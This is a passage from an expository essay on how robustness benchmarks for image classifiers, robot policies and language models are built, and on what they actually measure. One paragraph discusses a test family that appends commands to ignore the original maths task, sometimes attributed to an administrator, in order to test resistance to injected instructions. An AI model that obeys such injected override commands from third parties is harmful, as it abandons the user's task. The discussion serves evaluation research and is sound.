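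Five of the groups have natural interpretations as spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour changes. The sixth is a mixture that would probably have split up if the list of candidates had been longer. To check the groups, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. These losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for corruptions in different groups.

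They then asked how well the models' drops on a suite correlated with their drops on five natural test sets. For the balanced suites, the figures here are averages over 1,000 random selections:

| Natural test set | Balanced suites of 18 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
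| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| Mean | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

Coverage of the groups seems to matter more than the number of corruptions. Suites with one corruption from each of the six groups had a mean correlation of 0.716, slightly higher than ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions. The mean was only 0.668 for suites with three corruptions from each of two groups. It also fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues made suites of 12 corruptions increasingly unbalanced. These results give some empirical support to the earlier objection that ImageNet-C contains a lot of blur and no rotations.

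But the balanced suites aren't better for every purpose. ImageNet-P, which measures how often a prediction changes between slightly altered frames, has the lowest mean but is the best predictor for both ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Someone who expected use to resemble ImageNetV2 would therefore choose ImageNet-P.

These correlations are also much higher than those of Taori and colleagues. For corruptions and ImageNetV2, Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857, while Taori and colleagues reported 0.24. The measures differ, because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without adjusting for the drop that a model's base accuracy would predict. They say that base accuracies were comparable, but their models range from the small ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on additional data. More capable networks may lose less accuracy under both kinds of shift, which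 would raise the correlation even if robustness to corruptions had no other connection to robustness on natural images. This possibility doesn't matter to a buyer who wants to rank the models, but it weakens the case that the suites measure robustness as distinct from ability. Laugros and colleagues also used the same 21 models and five natural sets to find their selection rules and to make the comparison with ImageNet-C, so the improvement needs confirmation on other models and sets.

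### Changes in the answer

Corruption suites don't test changes in p(y|x), which Liu and colleagues found to be the most prevalent kind of shift in their tabular datasets. To determine this, they estimated how much of a model's lost accuracy came from such changes and how much from changes in p(x).

One of their cases is a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model is trained on data from California and then applied to people in Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico has a different mix of ages and occupations, so p(x) changes. A person with the same recorded age, education and job may also earn less there, which would change p(y|x).

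To separate the two, Liu and colleagues used a method that compares the places on records that are common in both. If p(x) is the distribution of inputs in the first place and q(x) the distribution in the second, the shared distribution is:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The density s(x) is high only where p(x) and q(x) are both high. If the model still does worse on Puerto Ricans after the evaluator weights both groups to match s(x), a difference in the mix of recorded attributes can't be the reason. The comparison works only for kinds of records that occur in both places.

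Liu and colleagues selected seven cases to illustrate a range of shifts:

| Prediction and change | Drop in accuracy | Share due to a changed relation between input and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
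| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case artificially by changing the proportions of age groups, because changes in p(x) dominated so few of their natural cases. Across 169 pairs of places or periods with a drop of more than 8 points, a change in p(y|x) accounted for over half the drop in 87% of pairs. (The paper's introduction puts the share with mainly this kind of change at 80%.) Since this count includes only large drops, it doesn't show how often p(y|x) changes when a model still performs well in a new setting.

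They attribute this to tables leaving out important information. The census records don't include local economic conditions, so two people with identical records can be in very different situations. A photograph of a lorry, by contrast, normally contains most of what a person needs to recognise it. As with the mascara review, the type of shift therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in x. If the records included local wages and prices, some of the change in p(y|x) might become a change in p(x).

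Standard tabular benchmarks seem to miss this. Liu and colleagues took five familiar tests that compare demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group (white men, for example), and tested it on the smallest (non-white women). They then compared its error with that of the best model for the smaller group:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\text{error of the transferred model}}{\text{error of the best model for the target group}} - 1$$

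A regret of 0 would mean that learning from the other group added no errors, and 100% would mean twice as many errors as necessary. The regret was small on all five tests, which suggests that the relation between the attributes and the answer was much the same in both groups. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks without facing a change in that relation, which caused most of the damage in the natural cases. Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods varied across the natural shifts, so ranking first on such a benchmark is weak evidence for using a method in Puerto Rico.

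*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), an expanded version of the study, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 90,000 method configurations. Changes in p(y|x) were still the most prevalent, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The expanded version comes from the same researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. Many of the datasets in the original study came from the US census, and most of its shifts were between places, so fraud detection or hospital records might show a different pattern.

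Still, a bank that wanted to move a credit model to a new country would need outcomes for at least some applicants there, because it would learn little by adding noise to applicants' recorded incomes. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting such data mainly from the kinds of people for whom the relation seems to have changed. In the income example, these included college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

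### Weighting the tests by use

The fog-and-blur example at the start showed that a plain average can favour the wrong classifier. How precisely the evaluator needs to know the proportions depends on the scores. Suppose Model A is right on 80% of blurred images and 50% of foggy ones, while Model B is right on 60% and 75%. Equal weights favour Model B:

| | Blur | Fog | Equal weights | 90% blur, 10% fog |
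|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| Model B | 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 61.5% |

If 90% of the degraded images in use are blurred, Model A is right on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of them, more than 15 points better than Model B. The two models tie when blur makes up 25/45, or about 56%, of the degraded images. A road authority that knows only that blur makes up between 70% and 95% can safely choose Model A. If its estimate were between 45% and 65%, it would need much better information to choose, but the choice would matter less because the models would perform about equally well.

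The weights should reflect how often each severity of a shift occurs, as well as how often the shift occurs at all. An unweighted average over five strengths of fog gives a fifth of the weight to the densest, which may occur on only one morning a year.

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik made a related criticism of experiments on people. Experimenters carefully sampled their subjects from a population but designed the situations themselves, usually by varying one factor and holding the others constant. Brunswik proposed representative design, in which the experimenter also samples situations from the environment to which the conclusions should apply. Most perturbation suites follow the approach he criticised.

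For the motorway camera, a representative test could use 1,000 frames drawn at random from a year of footage. Fog would appear together with headlights and slow traffic about as often as it does on the road. The sample would also include rain, insects on the lens and other conditions that nobody had thought to list. The average accuracy on these frames would directly estimate accuracy in use, without any rule for combining separate changes.

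The sample would be a poor way to study fog, however. If 2% of frames are foggy, it would contain about 20 of them, and at 60% accuracy the standard error would be 11 percentage points. The evaluator also couldn't tell whether the fog or the headlights had caused an error, as with any test that changes several things at once.

An evaluator can reduce the sampling error by collecting, say, 500 real foggy frames and giving them only 2% of the weight in the average. This brings the standard error for fog down to about 2 points. The StreetView test sets also use real photographs, chosen from another year or country with the other recorded attributes kept the same. But collecting such images takes more work than running a blur algorithm, and an evaluator can select only for conditions that have occurred and been recorded.

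Footage from last year may also misrepresent next year, and no choice of weights makes artificial fog look more like real fog.

### Whether the shift is new to the model

A test set may be a distribution shift for one model but not for another, because their training data differ. For example, ImageNet-R includes paintings and drawings. The people who collected ImageNet asked for photographs and excluded such images, so a painted lighthouse is new to a model trained only on ImageNet.

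Hendrycks and colleagues also tested networks first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. This reduced one large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram users post many drawings and other artwork, and the researchers had no reason to think the training data excluded them, so they concluded that they couldn't determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for these networks. Extra training on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled images, reduced a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The type of additional data seems to have mattered more than the amount, although the Instagram set was also about a hundred times larger than the larger ImageNet.

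A similar overlap occurs when developers train on the distortions used in a test, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged doing this. Taori and colleagues found, in line with earlier work, that such training mostly helped only with the corruption it used. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem, since AugMix and DeepAugment don't use the corruptions in ImageNet-C. But two distortions with different names can still affect a network in similar ways. One way to check for this is the overlap score of Laugros and colleagues, which measures how much training on one distortion helps with another.

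Models trained on huge collections of web images make the question harder to avoid. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, compared how much of their base accuracy such models retain under natural and artificial shifts. Their natural shifts include sketches and clip art, and their artificial shifts include noise, blur and computer-generated styles. Three of the models were:

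| Model | Base accuracy | Retained under natural shifts | Retained under artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 75.5% | 93.8% | 67.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 85.2% | 66.2% | 70.9% |

CLIP learned to match about 400 million images with their accompanying text. It ranks first of the three under natural shifts and last under artificial ones, such as those in ImageNet-C. An evaluator who tested only one kind of shift would have missed either its main strength or its main weakness.

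One possible explanation is that the web contains many sketches and few photographs with severe digital noise, so the natural tests were closer to CLIP's training data. Another, suggested by Feuer and colleagues, is that the artificial test sets contain many images that even people find extremely difficult. Both could be true, and these results can't distinguish between them.

Higher retention also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Multiplying base accuracy by average retention gives about 71% for both CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 under natural shifts. This estimate is rough because the natural test sets use different selections of categories, but it suggests that a buyer might have seen about as many errors with either model, despite their very different robustness scores.

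Whether overlap with the training data is a problem depends on the conclusion drawn from the test. The road authority wants few errors, and training on thousands of foggy motorways would help with that. The score will still be useful as long as the test frames themselves were not in the training set. But a researcher who claims that the classifier can handle unfamiliar conditions needs to know that the conditions were unfamiliar. When developers don't publish their training data, that claim is hard to support with any public test set, however realistic.

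### Simulated and real robots

Robotics researchers use simulation because real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. A simulated kitchen, like artificial fog, can look different from the real thing, and its physics can also be inaccurate. For robots, however, researchers can often build the same scene in simulation and in reality and compare the results.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) does this with a video generator instead of a conventional physics simulator. The generator, a version of Veo 2 further trained on robot data, takes the robot's planned movements and an image of the scene and produces the images that should follow. The robot policy responds to those images as if they came from its cameras. Human evaluators watch the resulting eight-second video and decide whether the robot completed the task.

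To test unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to change the starting scene along four axes:

- background, by adding a red, green or blue cloth;
- small distractors, by adding a soft toy 3 to 4 inches in size;
- large distractors, by adding one of 10 to 12 inches;
- object, by adding an unfamiliar item and telling the robot to handle it instead of the original one.

They then reproduced the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could and ran the same policies on a real two-armed robot. For their strongest policy, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across the axes was 0.86. Both in simulation and on the robot, distractors reduced success the least, a new background reduced it more, and a new object reduced it the most.

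If the correlation was calculated from only the four axes, it is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. The agreement about which changes were worst makes chance a less plausible explanation, but that agreement comes from the same few points.

The team also report a measure of errors in ranking, the mean maximum rank violation. For each of n conditions, it finds the largest difference in real success rates that the simulation put in the wrong order, and then averages these differences:

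$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

Here R is the real success rate, and v is 1 if the simulation orders conditions i and j wrongly and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0. The score across the four axes was 0.06, so the simulation must have misordered or tied at least one pair, but its ordering errors were small on average.

The Gemini Robotics Team also compared five policies on each axis. Simulated success rates were strongly correlated with real ones, especially for backgrounds and distractors. Every policy did badly on the object axis, which made them harder to tell apart, but the videos were still informative. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest policy went for a familiar banana.

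The simulator's predicted success rates were always lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use it to decide which weakness to work on or which policy to try first, but would still have to run the robot to learn the actual failure rate, or at least correct the predictions with real trials.

The experiment shows how well a simulated scene matches a real copy of that scene, but not whether soft toys and coloured cloths resemble what a robot will encounter in people's homes. Somebody would have to observe homes and count what changes there to find that out.

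The choice of axes also favours changes that an image editor can make. If a carrot were heavier but looked the same, nothing in the starting image would show the video generator the extra weight. Agreement between simulated and real trials on backgrounds and distractors gives little reason to trust the simulator on weight or friction. An evaluator who cares about those would need to check agreement on them separately.

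## Does a perturbation test what its label says?

Some of the robot policies in LIBERO-Plus score well on an axis called "language" without understanding language, so the label will probably mislead readers. One of the policies least affected by reworded instructions could do many of its tasks just as well with no instruction at all.

### A robot that didn't need its instructions

Fei and colleagues used a language model to reword the instructions by adding irrelevant details, replacing object names with common-sense descriptions, or changing the amount of reasoning needed to work out the task. Success fell by an average of 25.3 percentage points across the ten policies, the second smallest drop among the seven axes. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points.

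OpenVLA-OFT might have understood many different wordings. It might have looked for a few keywords, or it might have worked out the task from the camera images and hardly used the instruction. Fei and colleagues thought keywords an unlikely explanation, because replacing them with descriptions also did little harm. They then ran two further tests:

- Blank instruction: they removed the instruction entirely. On LIBERO's Object tasks, where the robot has to put a particular grocery item in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed.
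- Replaced goal: they kept the scene and named a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero. In nearly all the cases they examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, it put the soup in the basket when the instruction asked for butter.

So OpenVLA-OFT held up under rewording on these tasks because it was ignoring the words.

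Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also removed the instructions, and reported success rates (in %) for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
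| π0.5 | none | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

All ten Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction can tell the robot which one to do. A policy that did the same task every time would succeed in 10% of trials, which is about what both policies managed. (Fei and colleagues report a marked drop only on the Long tasks. The two papers disagree here, but the result from Fang and colleagues is easier to explain.)

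In the other groups, the scene often gives the task away. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes this with the conditional entropy of the instruction ℓ given the image v, which measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the policy has seen the scene:

$$H(\ell \mid v) = -\sum_{v,\ell} p(v,\ell)\,\log_2 p(\ell \mid v)$$

The entropy of the instruction given the scene is 0 bits if every scene comes with only one instruction, and 3.3 bits if ten instructions are equally common in a scene. According to the paper, the value for LIBERO's training data is extremely small, so a policy can learn to do well without reading the instruction. Rewording the instruction is therefore a weak test of language for any policy trained on these data.

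The scores under rewording fit this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on the reworded Object tasks in the final benchmark, but 53.2% on the reworded Goal tasks. The overall language score is an average over both tasks that require using the instruction and tasks that don't.

### Pairing a change to ignore with a change to follow

Evaluators should therefore pair any test of stability under a change that the model should ignore with a test of its response to a change that it should follow. Suppose the correct behaviour for an input x is y. Let t be a rewording that leaves y correct, and let u be a new instruction that makes y′ correct instead. For a model f, the two scores are:

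$$I = P\big(f(t(x)) = y\big), \qquad R = P\big(f(u(x)) = y'\big)$$

If a policy ignores its instructions, its I equals its base accuracy and its R is zero. The value of I alone can't distinguish this policy from one that understands every wording. R alone isn't enough either, because a policy might follow new instructions only when they use exactly the phrases it saw in training.

LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, tests how policies respond to new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. Given these instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task in 78.6%. The figures for π0.5 were 13.2% and 60.9%. Recording completions of the original task helps distinguish policies that ignore the new instruction from policies that can't do the new task.

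Fang and colleagues also removed the original target object from some of the scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had been drawing the robot away from the new task. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the difficulty of the new tasks.

A policy can also fail the response test without ignoring its instructions. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where a robot's gripper first closed, not only whether it completed the task. When they kept the scene but requested a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies still went where the scene's original task required. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 instead went where the requested object had been during training, so they did use the instruction, but to recall a location. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that policies ignore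 language therefore seems right for OpenVLA-OFT but too strong for the π models, even though all of them would score badly on a test that counted only completed tasks.

Moving the object and keeping the instruction wouldn't have revealed this difference. In that test, the scene's original task takes place where the requested object stood in training, so both kinds of policy go there.

### The same pairing in questionnaires

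Researchers who give personality tests to language models face a similar problem. They usually tell the model to answer as a particular person, and they assume that the answers depend on that person and on the meaning of the questions. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested this with 13 small open models. They used five personas, which should change the answers, and five versions each of four features that shouldn't:

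- the wording of the persona;
- the task instruction;
- the wording of the questionnaire item;
- the symbols for the five possible answers, such as 1–5 or A–E.

This gives 5⁴ = 625 supposedly equivalent prompts for every persona and item. Schwager and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for the five answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale. If a model moves from always choosing 3 to always choosing 4, the distance is 1. On a standard personality test, the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model. In most models, changing the task instruction or the answer symbols shifted the responses more than rewording the persona or the item did.

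They then calculated how much of the explained variation came from features that shouldn't matter. If R²ₖ is the share of the variation that feature k explains, the artefact share is:

$$\text{ASV} = \frac{\sum_{k} R^2_k}{\sum_{k} R^2_k + R^2_{\text{persona}}}$$

The sums cover the four irrelevant features. If these together explain 30% of the variation and the persona explains 20%, the artefact share is 30/50, or 60%. The artefact share exceeded 50% for a substantial proportion of the items, including some given to the largest models, which had 14 billion parameters.

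Some changes hardly affected the smallest models' answers. Schwager and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because the persona hardly affected those answers either. Like OpenVLA-OFT, these models were stable because they failed to use part of their input.

The artefact share depends on the personas as well as the model. Five similar people would give similar answers, so R² for the persona would be small even in a model that handled personas perfectly. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their persona descriptions may contain too little information about the traits the questionnaires measure.

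### When the correct answer changes

A test of stability makes sense only if the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. One of Fei and colleagues' examples rewords an instruction to push a plate to the front of the stove. The new version calls the plate "the flat surface used for holding food" and its destination "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A person might reasonably push the plate towards the control knobs, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to cope with new wording.

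Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, removed bad rewordings with acceptance gates, which are checks that every candidate must pass to enter the test suite. A language model generated 5,673 candidates from 100 school maths problems, in seven families with five levels each. The gates checked that the important numbers were still there, and language models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. Of the candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed.

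Six of the families should leave the answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors and other noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background material, and conflicting instructions. In the remaining family, the question has no answer, and the correct response is to point this out. This family provides the response test that a suite of only rewordings lacks.

Four models took the test. Golsefid's stability score is accuracy with more weight on tests whose text changed more:

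| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed accuracy | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Extra background material | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on any of the models. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, the first three recognised this only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, recognised it 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have made the models less likely to point out the flaw. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they recognised 92–95% of the problems with missing information.

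Golsefid notes that the language models judging in these gates could make systematic errors, and recommends comparing a sample of their decisions with people's. The gates may also change the mix of problems. Phi4-mini scored higher with extra background material than with none, which might mean that more of the easier problems passed that gate. Comparing each admitted test with the unperturbed version of the same problem would remove this difference in the mix.

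In the tests of conflicting instructions, it isn't clear which answer is correct. The tests add commands such as an order to disregard the original task, sometimes in the name of an administrator, and count only the answer to the original problem as correct. That scoring makes sense if the command comes from a malicious third party, but a user who writes a maths problem and then says to ignore it may want the model to obey. All four models fell below 80% of their base accuracy at some level of this family, which shows that added commands affect them but not necessarily that they misunderstood the task.

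### When the difficulty changes

A perturbation can leave the answer unchanged and still make the task harder. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, tried to avoid this with a very simple problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing the numbers shouldn't make the problem harder as long as they stay small.

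GPT-4 answered each of four versions of the problem 60 times. It was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. This pattern held both with prompts to think carefully and with prompts to give only the final answer.

Control problems helped locate the difficulty. In one, Alice again has four sisters and one brother, but the question is how many girls there are. The answer is still five, and the model still has to add Alice to her sisters. Models generally solved the control problems, so they could read the sentence and do the sum. They had more trouble counting sisters from the brother's point of view.

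The published version of the study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, did clearly better but still fluctuated strongly between versions. None of these models is recent, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

Even here, the versions differ in more than the numbers. The one GPT-4 got right mentions the brothers first, and the one it got wrong mentions the sisters first. Neither difference should matter, so the result is still good evidence of fragility, but it doesn't show which difference caused the failure. Some mistakes are also harder to detect in some versions than in others. With four sisters and one brother, a model that wrongly added up Alice's siblings would still get the correct answer, five.

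### When a second feature changes

Typing errors also change more than spelling. Language models process text as tokens, often whole words or large parts of words, and a misspelled word may split into several unusual tokens. A drop in performance could therefore come from the different tokens rather than the wrong letters.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared six kinds of text perturbation in small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They measured, among other things, how much a model's generated text differs between the clean and the altered input, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). GPT-2 scored 0.544 when they replaced 5% of the characters at random and 0.205 when they replaced 5% of the words.

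If words have five letters and each letter has a 5% chance of changing, then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the words will contain an error. Changing 5% of letters therefore affects more than four times as many words as changing 5% of words, even though the two perturbations have the same nominal strength. Comparing them at 5% can't show that GPT-2 copes better with wrong words than with wrong letters.

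Chan and colleagues used a stricter comparison to study deliberate attacks. They replaced selected tokens with ones chosen to confuse the model, and separately replaced the tokens at the same positions in the original text with random ones. The attack did more damage than the random replacements, and the number and position of the changes can't explain the difference because they were the same in both cases.

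### When the scoring method depends on the wording

A model can also give the same correct answer in different words and get different scores. Suppose the expected answer is "lorry", and the model writes "lorry" in response to one prompt and "a heavy goods vehicle" in response to another. An exact-match scorer will mark the second answer wrong, so the change of prompt will appear to have caused an error.

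Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much such scoring contributes to apparent prompt sensitivity. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and where possible they scored the results in two ways. The usual methods compared the probabilities a model assigned to the multiple-choice options, or extracted its answer by fixed rules. In the alternative, the model wrote its answer and another language model judged whether it meant the same as the correct one.

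On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

The judge doesn't always need to be a language model. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the usual method, which used software that recognises equivalent expressions, produced rankings about as stable as a language model's.

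Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This seems right for average scores, but less so for individual answers. When people checked a sample of answers, 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. These differences can cancel out in the average, but they matter to a user who asks a question only once. Rankings weren't always stable either. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

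The questionnaire study may have a similar problem, because Schwager and colleagues also read the answers from probabilities. They point out that researchers could repeat the analysis with answers the models write out.

### How to check a label

To check whether a perturbation preserves the correct answer, an evaluator can show some people only the original task and others only the altered one, then compare where the two groups say the plate should go. If people check 100 randomly chosen rewordings this way and find no problems, up to about 3% of all the rewordings could still change the correct answer (at 95% confidence). That might explain a 2-point drop in score, but not a 15-point drop. Agreement about the answer also doesn't show that the tasks are equally difficult.

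To match difficulty, an evaluator can use control problems like the ones about Alice, which need most of the same steps. If a model solves the controls but fails the original, the step that the controls leave out is a likely cause. People's response times and error rates can also help, but a change that makes no difference to people, such as using unusual tokens, may still make a task harder for a model.

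An evaluator can also implement the same axis in several ways. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robot instructions with replaced words, shuffled words, missing words and a generic command such as "do something". Using several versions helps because a policy that doesn't need the words might still fail on a blank instruction, simply because the input is unusual. With the generic command, a version of π0 that included the paper's own method scored 96.2% on the Object tasks and 5.4% on the Goal tasks. OpenVLA-OFT showed nearly the same contrast with blank instructions, so the empty input is unlikely to be the cause of the contrast. But several implementations can share a flaw. For example, if they all use scenes that reveal the task, they will all make the policy seem better at language than it is.

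Finally, an evaluator can increase the strength of the perturbation and plot a dose-response curve. If performance falls steadily as fog gets thicker, the perturbation is probably the cause. But the curve doesn't show which feature of the fog is responsible, because contrast also falls as the fog thickens.

The levels also have to measure the strength of the perturbation. LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels by how many of four policies solved them. Those four policies therefore score 100% at the easiest level and 0% at the hardest by definition, so the decline is not evidence about the perturbations. Golsefid's overall accuracy curve falls sharply at level 5, where o4-mini scores 65%, compared with 98% on unperturbed problems. But much of that fall comes from the impossible premises, which are a different kind of unanswerable question rather than a stronger version of the kinds at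 lower levels.

For most of the other families, Golsefid measures the dose by how much the text changed:

$$\text{magnitude} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. Doubling a problem's length with harmless padding gives a magnitude of 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Changing a single digit gives one close to zero, even though it may change the answer. The measure is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much harder a problem has become.

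The shape of a curve can also depend on which outcome the evaluator plots. When Chan and colleagues increased the share of random characters from 30% to 50%, the difference between GPT-2's generated text and the original rose from 0.883 to 0.932. But the model's average prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, improved from 7.21 to 6.73. This may be because very noisy text breaks into short tokens that are easier to guess. An evaluator who plotted only the loss might conclude that the extra noise had helped.

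## Is a perturbation axis a trait of the model?

A perturbation axis is a way that tests differ, and it may not match any latent trait, which is a way that models differ. Fog is an axis because an evaluator can write an algorithm that adds more or less of it to a picture. Robustness to fog is a trait only if some models have more of it than others and this difference explains their scores. Evidence for such a trait has to come from testing many models and checking which scores rise and fall together across them.

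### What a trait would do to the scores

The simplest statistical model of a trait has one factor:

$$x_{ma} = \mu_a + \lambda_a\,\theta_m + e_{ma}$$

- x_ma is the score of model m on axis a, such as a classifier's accuracy in fog.
- μ_a is the average score on that axis across all the models, so a harmful perturbation has a low μ_a.
- θ_m is the model's position on the trait. It has no subscript a, because the same value has to account for the model's scores on every axis. By convention, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
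- λ_a is the loading, the number of points by which the score rises when θ_m rises by one standard deviation.
- e_ma is everything else about this model on this axis, including sampling error.

Suppose classifiers average 60% in fog and the loading is 8. A classifier one standard deviation above average on the trait should then score 68%. If it scores 65%, its e is −3.

If the leftover terms are unrelated to the trait and to each other, the covariance between two axes a and b across the models is:

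$$\text{Cov}(x_a, x_b) = \lambda_a \lambda_b$$

The averages μ_a and μ_b don't appear in this formula, so how much a perturbation lowers scores on average is no evidence for or against a trait.

In 2003, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that the equation makes sense only if θ is something real that exists whether or not anyone tests for it. They rejected the view, held by some statisticians, that θ is a convenient summary of the correlations. The definition of validity they built on this argument the following year requires an attribute that exists and causes the scores. On their account, a good statistical fit isn't enough to show that a test measures a trait.

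They also argued that a factor found by comparing people describes differences between people, and needn't describe what happens inside any one of them. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a person who speeds up usually makes more mistakes. Similarly, classifiers that do well in fog may also tend to do well in snow, but it doesn't follow that training one of them on fog will improve it in snow.

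### A large drop without a trait

Here are four invented classifiers for the motorway camera, with their accuracy in four conditions:

| Classifier | Clear | Fog | Low sun | Spray on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 45% | 52% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 65% | 66% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Average drop | | 30 points | 20 points | 16 points |

Fog lowers every classifier's accuracy by exactly 30 points. It does the most damage of the three perturbations, so a road authority with foggy roads needs to know about it. But because the drop is the same for every classifier, the fog scores show no differences between classifiers beyond those in their accuracy on clear pictures. The scores therefore give no evidence of a separate trait called "fog robustness".

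(The drops are equal only in percentage points. Fog divides A's odds of a correct answer by 6 and D's by 3.5, so on that scale it hurts A more. Even then, clear accuracy determines the size of the drop.)

Low sun and spray, by contrast, have different names but rank the classifiers identically, because the loss from spray is always 80% of the loss from low sun. Accuracy on clear pictures doesn't predict either loss. The table therefore contains evidence of one difference between the classifiers beyond base accuracy, perhaps in how accurately they classify pictures with glare. Listing "good in low sun" and "good with spray" as separate strengths of classifier C would count that difference twice.

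Four classifiers are too few to establish this, since two unrelated rankings of four would agree completely 1 time in 24. The pattern could also fail to hold for a fifth classifier trained on pictures with spray.

### When base accuracy predicts the rest

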